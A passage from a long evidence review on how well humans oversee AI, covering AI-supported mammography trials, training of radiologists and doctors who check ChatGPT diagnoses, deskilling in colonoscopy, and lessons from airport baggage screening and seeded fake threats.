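| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether it would lead to more interval cancers, and showed that any increase was within the 20% that the researchers had set as acceptable. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI prevents them.

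The readers found 76 more cancers with the AI, yet only 11 fewer cancers appeared over the next two years. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to find, so most of the extra ones would probably not have appeared within two years. Some must be slow-growing cancers caught early, which may spare women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Encouragingly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, the AI group had no more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, and its interval cancers included fewer large ones (38 against 48).

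Hernström and colleagues showed readers the score to create a "beneficial bias", making them quicker to suspect cancer where it was common and slower where it was rare. This follows the threshold formula, and the difference in risk is large. When Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same version of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, about 6% of women with a score of 10 had cancer, compared with 0.2% of the rest.

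The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the readers' skill. The researchers tested the scores, the marks, the recall instruction and the new division of work as a package. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read for. All but two had more than five years' experience. A programme with less experienced staff might lose more by giving nine out of ten mammograms to one reader.

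The readers did more than follow the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in the highest-risk group. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls, raising the total by over a third. The increase in cancers found was 20% when the first 80,000 women had taken part and 29% at the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest the readers may have improved with practice, though the difference could also be due to chance.

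### Germany: two readers and a late alert

In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every mammogram. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The AI, made by the German company Vara, tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. It classified another 1.5% as highly suspicious, but alerted a radiologist only if they had called one of these normal. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

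The radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without. Much of the increase was in cancers confined to the milk ducts, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The study did not yet have data on interval cancers.

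These rates depend on a large statistical correction, because the radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI. Some used Vara's software to read the mammograms it had tagged normal and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before the correction, the AI group had only about 8% more cancers detected per woman than the comparison group, and it also had more recalls. Eisemann and colleagues checked the result with several other methods and got similar answers, but a randomised trial like MASAI would not have needed the correction.

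Radiologists in the study saw 2,233 alerts from the AI and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts had also flagged cancers.

Readers added much less on mammograms the AI had tagged normal. They recalled 1,905 women with these mammograms and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every six recalls among the other women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody read the mammograms tagged normal, the programme would still find 16.7% more cancers than standard screening, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% fewer mammograms to read. Reading time would fall by less, about 45%, because radiologists already read these mammograms faster than the others (39 seconds on average, compared with 67).

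Ridley (2026), in *Week in Review*, reports that researchers in Spain had success with a similar protocol, in which radiologists read only about a third of examinations.

### A newer model or a lower threshold

Larsen and colleagues measured what a better model adds by comparing Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1, which became available to clinics in December 2024. Both versions scored 117,709 past Norwegian screenings, including 737 cancers that radiologists had found at the time and 200 interval cancers.

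The new version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of the interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the old version. So the upgrade improved detection of cancers that two human readers had been able to find, but not of those they had missed. It could still be valuable in a workflow like MASAI's, where a higher score brings in a second reader. If the AI marked more of the visible cancers, the lack of a mark would also mislead readers less often. But Larsen and colleagues note that several AI systems now have similar accuracy on Norwegian mammograms, and suggest that they may be near the limit of what an AI can achieve alone.

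A programme can also change the AI score that triggers a second reader. The change costs almost nothing, but the extra readings take time. The table shows the trade-off, calculated from the Norwegian data for all 937 cancers of both kinds.

| Scores that get a second reader | Women, version 1.7 | Cancers, version 1.7 | Women, version 2.1 | Cancers, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 10% | 732 (78%) | 11% | 778 (83%) |
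| 9 and 10 | 21% | 812 (87%) | 21% | 833 (89%) |
| 8 to 10 | 32% | 844 (90%) | 32% | 860 (92%) |

With the old version, lowering the threshold from 10 to 9 sends 80 more cancers to a second reader but adds 13,334 readings, or 167 for each additional cancer. At 67 seconds each, those readings take about 250 hours. Going down to 8 requires 384 readings for each additional cancer. Upgrading the software while keeping the threshold at 10 sends 46 more cancers to a second reader and adds only about 640 readings, or 14 for each additional cancer.

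The upgrade adds many more cancers per reading than the lower threshold does. But radiologists had already found all of the upgrade's net additional cancers, while 35 of the 80 that the lower threshold adds were interval cancers. This advantage is modest, because a random selection of the same number of women would have included about 23 interval cancers. A second reader may also still miss a cancer on a mammogram to which the AI gave a high score.

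Another threshold determines when the AI marks a suspicious area. Taib and colleagues advise vendors to set it so that the AI misses few cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But a lower threshold produces more marks, and readers in their study took 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on those with none. Readers who see false marks all day may also come to trust true ones less, which a test of 60 cases can't show.

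### What courses and practice tests achieve

Radiologists get little feedback on the cancers they miss. Someone who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year will see about 30 cancers. *Look how far we have come*, an article on training for screening readers, points out that audits can take several years to collect enough cases to judge a reader. Practice tests give feedback faster because they include many cancers and show the answers at the end. In BREAST, the Australian and New Zealand programme, radiologists read 60 cases in about two hours and then see what they missed.

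Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014), in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, ran a randomised trial of two courses built around 40 practice cases. American radiologists worked through the cases on a DVD, attended an eight-hour seminar taught by experts, or received no course until the trial ended. Of the 119 who started, 102 completed a final test of 110 mammograms, generally three to nine months after the course.

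| Average change in percentage points | DVD | Seminar | No course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | +3.7 | +4.1 | +0.3 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | +1.9 | −0.1 | +3.4 |

The gain in cancers found was therefore three or four points more than in the group without a course, and it was not statistically significant. The DVD group improved at recalling the cases that a panel of experts would have recalled, but this improvement only just reached significance. After adjustment for starting performance, the cases this group recalled were also more likely to be cancers. The seminar cost more but had the less favourable result, because its group became significantly worse than the comparison group at clearing healthy women.

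The averages also allow a rough estimate of d′, although the trial counted a cancer as found only if the radiologist marked the right place. By this estimate, d′ rose by about 0.16 in the DVD group and 0.10 in the group without a course. The difference, 0.06, is a tenth of what it would take to raise a catch rate from 60% to 80% without more false alarms. The trial had fewer than the 160 radiologists Geller and colleagues had planned for, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group without a course received feedback on its first test, which may itself have trained them.

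One other randomised trial, by Carney and colleagues, tested a 90-minute online course meant to reduce unnecessary recalls. Few radiologists took part, and the course made no difference to their recall rates.

Practice tests can make readers more suspicious without making them better. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* compared radiologists' results on a training set with immediate feedback and on a BREAST test set they read afterwards. The radiologists found 11.4% more of the cancers in the second set, but their ability to clear healthy women fell by 18.5%. The evidence on skill was mixed, since a measure based on finding the cancer's exact location rose by 11% while the area under the curve fell by 5.4%. The study had no comparison group, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

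*Radiologist Self-training* says that regular annual practice with BREAST can improve performance by up to 30%, which is the top of a range, not an average. Tanya Geertse and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of extra training, and 17 reported an improvement on at least one measure, according to Health Imaging's *Supplemental training packs potential to improve performance in reading screening mammograms*. That result is easier to achieve when a study has several measures. The reviewers wanted more research on performance in actual screening, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Training boosts radiologists' mammography performance* (2019).

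The evidence on Britain's PERFORMS scheme, an annual test of difficult cases, supports using it for selection more than for training. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) matched the test scores of 447 readers to three years of their screening results. Readers who found many cancers in practice scored higher on the test than readers who both found few cancers and recalled many healthy women. A programme could use such a test to identify readers who need help, but the study doesn't show that taking the test improved anyone's reading.

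### Which purchase finds more cancers

MASAI's workflow raised the share of cancers found by 6.7 percentage points and reduced workload. The DVD course raised that share by 3.4 points compared with no course, but this was in a test rather than in practice, and the gain may be due to chance. The evidence for the workflow is much stronger.

Training takes little time in total in this setting, however, because so few people do the reading. An eight-hour course for all 16 of MASAI's radiologists would take 128 hours. If it added 3.4 points in practice, they would find about 12 more of the 355 cancers in the standard group. At 30 seconds a reading, the new workflow saved about 400 hours, roughly three times what the course would take. A programme could therefore adopt the workflow and use some of the time it saves for training.

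The workflow also affects how much training helps. If each reader misses 30% of cancers, independently of the other, and training cuts this to 25%, a programme with one reader finds five more cancers in every 100, while a programme with two finds fewer than three more, because the second reader would have caught some of them anyway. Single reading therefore makes training more valuable, but only for the cancers that get one reader, and in the Norwegian data about four in five would still get two.

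AI can partly replace specialist skill. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. These same readers may be the most likely to be misled when the AI is wrong, as the inexperienced radiologists were in Dratsch's experiment.

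Geller and colleagues tested courses that taught radiologists to read mammograms, not to check an AI. Taib's readers already knew how to find most of the cancers they later missed, so another reading course might not have helped them. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. Some direct evidence supports better tooling. In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, manipulated cases misled junior radiologists 41.7% of the time without heatmaps meant to explain the AI's output, and 20.0% of the time with them. Senior radiologists with the heatmaps were still wrong in about one in six cases.

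A trial could separate the effects by assigning women to screening with or without AI, and radiologists to training or no training. It would need to count the cancers that the AI missed and the readers caught, a number that can't be worked out from MASAI's published totals.

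## Doctors checking a chatbot's diagnoses: a 20-hour course and a warning light

A chatbot such as ChatGPT gives a doctor a written diagnosis with reasons, whereas the AI systems that radiologists use give a number or mark a spot on an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that fluent, confident language may make doctors more likely to accept a mistake, though none of the studies it reviewed had tested this directly.

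Researchers led from Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan have run three randomised trials of how doctors use advice from ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI trained on vast amounts of text. The doctors worked through up to six written cases. For each, they gave possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps, and graders scored the answers from 0 to 100%.

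| | Access trial | Flawed-advice trial | Warning-light trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 58 | 44 | 72 |
| What every doctor had | At least 10 hours' training | A 20-hour course and ChatGPT | At least 10 hours' training, and ChatGPT with errors in half the cases |
| What only one group had | ChatGPT | Errors in three of six cases | An accuracy figure and a coloured light |
| Effect on score, in percentage points | +27.5 | −14.0 | +7.6 |
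| 95% confidence interval | 22.8 to 32.2 | −19.7 to −8.3 | 1.4 to 13.9 |

Every doctor in all three trials had taken a course in using language models, so none of the trials measures what a course achieves.

### What trained doctors gain from a chatbot

The access trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and, according to LUMS, was published in *Nature Health*. The plan listed in the AEA RCT Registry as *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* required the training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that doctors who could consult GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored 71.4% on average, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

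GPT-4o on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who consulted it. The doctors got about 70% of the gain they could have had by copying its answers, and a doctor who could also recognise its mistakes would have gained even more. The written cases already contained the findings that a doctor would have to get from a real patient, so this result doesn't show that a clinic could do without the doctor.

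When Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave American physicians access to a language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the physicians' scores did not improve significantly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that AI training may be one reason some later studies found larger benefits. But the Pakistani and American trials also differed in their doctors and models, so the course may not account for all of the gain in the Pakistani trial.

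Doctors can also improve a lot without a course. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians answered four questions about a patient with chest pain, consulted GPT-4 and then revised their answers. The researchers gave no guidance on how to question the chatbot. The average score rose from 47% to 65% among the half who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among the half who saw a Black woman. Much of the improvement came from one question that only 12% had answered correctly at first. The Pakistani doctors also scored low without the chatbot, so they had plenty of room to improve with or without a course.

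### What wrong advice costs

*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) sets out the design of the flawed-advice trial, run in the summer of 2025. The course covered what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Both groups received the same six cases with GPT-4o's recommendations, but the researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations for one group. Doctors could choose whether to look at the advice.

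*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. For the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages include the three cases where both groups got sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm in those cases, the whole loss came from the other three, at about 28 points each. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the doctors who read the flawed advice probably lost more.

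Bad advice still affected doctors who had taken the course, but the course may have reduced the harm. To test this, researchers would have to give the course to a random half of the doctors and then show flawed advice to all of them. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than with none.

Doctors in the access trial gave too little weight to a model that was usually more accurate than they were (automation neglect), while those in the flawed-advice trial gave too much weight to a model when it was wrong (automation bias). Together, the trials suggest that doctors needed a better way to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, which in signal detection terms means higher sensitivity, and that more trust or more suspicion would not solve the problem.

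If a chatbot is wrong in 10% of cases, the 28-point estimate implies that doctors would lose roughly 2.8 points on average to its errors. Halving the error rate would recover 1.4 points, and so would training or tooling that halved the loss from each error. The real loss per error could be larger, because a doctor who sees a bad recommendation only every few days has less reason to become suspicious than one who sees three bad ones out of six.

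The study of a diagnostic copilot comes closer to measuring a catch rate than a score of this kind does. Its AI listened to simulated consultations and suggested diagnoses while the doctor was still asking questions. In 29 of the 51 cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis. The catch rate was therefore at most 43%, since some doctors in the other 22 cases may have given a different wrong diagnosis.

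### A warning light made from other models

The warning-light trial, in 2026, tested a tool for telling good answers from bad. Syfrah (2026), a website that lists clinical trials, describes the plan. When doctors opened ChatGPT's advice, they first saw how accurate it was on standard medical datasets. Below that was the recommendation with a coloured signal, based on the answers of three other models:

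- Red meant that the other models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that level but short of 100%.
- Green meant that the models agreed completely, although the usual cautions still applied.

The comparison group saw the same kind of advice without either cue. Both groups had taken a course, so the 7.6-point difference is what the cues added to training. This is good evidence that training alone leaves room for improvement, although the interval runs from a barely noticeable gain of 1.4 points to a gain of 13.9.

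The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can affect how much a doctor trusts the chatbot overall, but only the colour, which changes from case to case, can show which recommendation is wrong. Because the same doctors saw both cues, the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

The warning-light trial's plan awards 18 points for the best diagnosis, while the flawed-advice trial's plan awards only two, so the scores measure different mixtures of skills. The light therefore did not necessarily recover half of the 14 points that doctors lost to flawed advice.

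Neither registered outcome separates cases with wrong advice from cases with sound advice, which matters to a clinic deciding whether to buy the tool. If the whole gain came from the flawed cases, it was about 15 points per flawed case, and a clinic whose chatbot errs in 10% of cases would gain only 1.5 points on average. If doctors gained equally in every case, because green lights also led them to accept good advice, the clinic would gain the full 7.6 points.

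The light can also mislead, because language models learn from much of the same text. A case that misleads ChatGPT may also mislead the models behind the light, and the doctor then sees a wrong diagnosis marked green. Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 errors, and each of the other three models has a 20% chance of repeating each one. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will repeat fewer than one of the 100 errors on average. But if 20 of the errors come from a misconception that all the models share, at least 20 will get a green light.

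The damage depends on how doctors respond to the light. Suppose they catch 60% of errors without it, and with it they catch 80% of errors marked red or orange and 30% of those marked green. If 20 of every 100 errors are marked green, they catch 70, compared with 60 without the light. The advantage disappears once 40 are marked green.

The trial probably made shared mistakes look rarer than they are. Researchers planted the errors, and the other models were probably less likely to repeat these than mistakes ChatGPT made by itself. A fairer test would use ChatGPT's own mistakes and report how many got a green light.

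The warning light requires three more model answers per case and takes almost none of the doctor's time. A 20-hour course takes as long as 120 cases at ten minutes each. That is a reasonable amount of time for a doctor who will see thousands of patients, provided that the course works.

### Trials that randomise the training

Some researchers have compared people they trained to use AI with people they didn't, mostly members of the public doing tasks outside medicine. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), some participants answered four practice questions with feedback and, when they were wrong, an explanation of why the correct answer was better than theirs. They then answered reasoning questions with advice from an AI that was right on four out of every six. With the tutorial, people who had overestimated their own ability used the AI's advice more appropriately, but the training may have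 hurt those who had underestimated themselves.

In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants practised something closer to an overseer's job, debugging an AI by looking for flaws in its advice and explanations. The researchers hoped this would teach them when to accept the advice and when to reject it. Instead, participants relied on the AI less without getting better at choosing when to rely on it. The misinformation game similarly made students doubt both true and false posts.

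Feedback on each answer looks more promising. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the correct answer after every round, and within a few rounds they adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy. The paper points out that people seldom get such feedback outside a laboratory. They mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and the consequences of bad financial or dietary advice may take years to appear.

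Doctors may not learn that an AI is wrong just by seeing what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians used an AI that sorted fictitious patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not, when in fact all were equally sensitive. The physicians treated the patients one by one and saw the results, yet struggled to learn that the labels meant nothing. One patient's recovery is weak evidence about a label, because some patients recover and others don't under either label. Practice cases with deliberate AI errors, where the doctor learns at once whether the AI was right, would give much clearer feedback than clinical experience.

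Studies of general AI literacy courses tend not to measure whether people catch errors. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people play the part of a language model being trained. These 141 people rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, possibly because both had learned about AI's limitations. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model for a science task, at least in the short term. It recommends judging such courses by what people do as well as what they report about themselves.

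Medical trials can also fail to separate the effect of training from the effect of access to the AI. In *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, one group had five minutes of training in ChatGPT and then used it, while the other had five minutes of training in literature search and used the internet. Any difference between the groups could come from the chatbot rather than the training. None of these experiments measures how much a course raises the share of an AI's errors that practising doctors catch.

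### Skill that wears out

Even if an organisation pays for skilled overseers, their skill may fade, and working with AI could speed this up. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen, but the doctor still has to spot any it misses.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall was plausibly between 1.6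 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If the doctors had become worse at looking, they would have been missing about a fifth of the patients they used to identify. But the study was observational, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new mix of patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have spent less time looking because they were busier.

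The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. However, Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the patients probably still differed in other ways, and that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent examining the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

In the same months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies done with AI, more than in those done without it but fewer than before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group had grown used to it and did worse without it. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before. The low figure also fits the simpler explanation that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

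A larger study from Norway found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
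| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used the AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, that rise disappeared once the AI was removed, so using it had not taught them to see better. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen to 0.69 times their earlier level, which is below that range, so a drop of that size looks unlikely in Norway.

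Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The loss could also be limited to small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out.

Japanese data collected over three years also show no decline in how often doctors found adenomas without AI. But a letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found proportionally more than twice as many invasive cancers in colonoscopies without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the overall detection rate could stay high while doctors got worse at finding the growths that matter most.

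The evidence that AI erodes skill is too weak to justify using a particular rate of loss in a budget, but even moderate fading would change what training is worth. Suppose a course prevents 400 missed errors in its first year and the benefit then halves every year. Over three years it prevents 700, compared with 1,200 if the skill lasted. An annual refresher that restored the full benefit would prevent the other 500.

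Working without AI on some days may not be enough to maintain doctors' skills. The Polish clinics already did this, and the fall in detection appeared on those days.

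## Airport baggage screening and the problem of rare errors

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags for hours, and almost none contain a weapon or a bomb. People who oversee a good AI do similar work, since nearly everything they check is correct. Psychologists have spent two decades studying why screeners miss rare threats, and airports have tried to improve screening through training, screener selection and automation.

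### How rarity raises the miss rate

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search artificial bags for hidden targets. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate quadrupled, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in other experiments, changing only how often targets appeared raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

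Even trained screeners miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Wolfe's group later tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags held a threat and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags held a threat and the screeners learned after each bag whether they had been right. In the fifth, threats were rare again. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when threats were common. They also did better in the last block than in the first three, so the practice in between seems to have helped.

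The effect also appears in real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Some of the difference may be because people tend to be more careful in a test session than on an ordinary working day.

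*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect bags. Players were very bad at finding the rarest items. Detection fell with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each halving of the frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Some kinds of AI error are also much rarer than others, so overseers may cope well with a system that is wrong in 2% of cases and still miss nearly all instances of a particular fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

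### Demanding more evidence and giving up sooner

Wolfe's explanation is that people shift two thresholds when threats are rare. They demand more evidence before calling something a threat (the criterion in signal detection theory), and they spend less time searching before deciding that nothing is there. Eye-tracking studies support the claim that they stop sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer of the objects in each image as targets become rarer.

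Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", while their sensitivity did not change consistently. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but its true size is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

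Feedback on every answer made the shift larger, because people mostly learned from it that threats are rare. Someone who hears "correct, nothing there" forty times in a row will expect to hear it again. In two applied tasks, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the shift appeared only when people got feedback. Overseers seldom get such feedback at work, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much their catch rate would fall.

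When a category becomes rare, people sorting things without feedback can start to apply it too broadly. In one experiment, people judged whether coloured dots were blue or purple, and as blue dots became rare, they started calling purple dots blue. An overseer who hardly ever sees a real error might likewise start rejecting outputs for minor flaws. But studies of applied visual search have not reliably found this effect so far.

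Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more rare targets. That remedy was short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback, followed by ordinary work without feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as a shift in the criterion would.

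Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. Suppose a burst raises an overseer's catch rate from 70% to 88% with no change in sensitivity. If the false-alarm rate started at 5%, it rises to about 16%. When 10% of outputs are wrong, the overseer raises between five and six extra false alarms for each extra error caught. When 1% are wrong, the overseer raises about 60. An airport may accept that many false alarms because each one takes only a few minutes to resolve by searching a bag.

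### Fake threats on real X-rays

The idea of planting targets is much older than its use in airports. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent that people had often suggested adding artificial signals to the work of radar monitors and factory inspectors. Airports use a form of seeded errors called threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it.

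*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, studied 1.2 million projections, which are fake threats inserted into the X-ray images of bags. The machines showed them to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, in 2.9% of bags. About 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. The usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching it took between 159 and 324 projections per screener, depending on the period.

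The number rose over the years because the screeners' scores rose. Once nearly everyone finds more than 90% of the fake threats, it is hard to tell good screeners from weak ones by their scores. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest pictures when the average approaches 90%.

The scores also predicted who would catch real objects. In about 1,200 covert tests, screeners stopped 79% of attempts to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener one standard deviation better on fake threats had nearly one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance of passing to about 85%. But screeners found a larger share of the fake threats than of the real objects, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener catches 90% of real objects. In an earlier study at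 an international airport, screeners judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic.

The airport could not measure false alarms this way, because screeners also rejected bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water, and the system recorded only totals. A high score could therefore mean that a screener was skilled or that they rejected bags too readily. An organisation overseeing an AI can tell the two apart by also inserting outputs it knows are correct and counting how many the overseer rejects.

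Seeding bags with fake threats takes little of screeners' time. Screeners saw an average of 345 projections each in half a year and had to inspect each bag again once the fake threat was gone. At ten seconds a bag, the repeat inspections add up to about an hour of work per screener.

Seeding is better established as a way to measure the catch rate than as a way to raise it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every image. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that the item they suspected was not a projection. An overseer of an AI system could likewise assume that a suspicious output is safe after learning that it wasn't seeded.

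### Training and choosing screeners

American screeners must complete 40 hours in the classroom and 60 hours on the job before they work alone, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Many European airports add regular computer practice, with images suited to each screener's current level. In *Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners*, 97 screeners practised for about eight months, with a target of at least one 20-minute session a week. They became substantially better at detecting prohibited items, but because all of them trained, some of the improvement may have come from taking the same test three times.

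Another study followed screeners who did different amounts of training between annual tests. It also found strong improvement for guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. The evidence that practice works is better for baggage screening than for the mammography courses, perhaps because screeners practise every week for months while those radiologists took a single course. At 20 minutes a week, a year of practice takes about 17 hours.

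People may learn only a narrow skill from practice. When volunteers spent five sessions looking for knives in cluttered bags, they became faster and more sensitive. Their eye movements showed that they had become better at recognising a knife once they looked at it, but not at scanning the bag. Some of that skill disappeared when the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives. Overseers who train on one AI model's errors may similarly lose part of the benefit when a new model makes different ones.

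One way around this is to teach people what harmless items look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* taught novices to recognise 14 categories of permitted items, and in four experiments they could use this knowledge to search simulated bags. Similar training might suit overseers who can't predict how an AI will fail but can learn what its correct outputs have in common. The method has not yet been shown to work with professional screeners at a checkpoint.

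Airports gain by hiring screeners who can already spot threats at awkward angles, behind other objects or in crowded bags, because training only partly improves this ability. *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006) describes a test of this ability for job applicants. It uses 256 X-ray images, half of them with a gun or a knife. Scores on the test correlated above 0.5 with how well screeners later detected projected threats on the job.

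Experience alone is a poor substitute for testing a person's ability. *When experience does not promote expertise* tested how well security professionals match faces to identity documents and found that the professionals failed to detect rare fakes.

### What automated detection adds

Software can also mark possible explosives on the screener's display. This helps with bare explosives, which are hard to recognise because they have no wires or detonator and often look like harmless organic material. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, summarises a comparison of three such systems. A reliable system increased detection when screeners did poorly without it. Whether screeners acted on an alarm depended on how likely it was to indicate a real explosive.

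That likelihood changes enormously with prevalence. Take a detector that marks 90% of explosives and 10% of harmless bags:

| Share of bags with explosives | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in many experiments | 90% |
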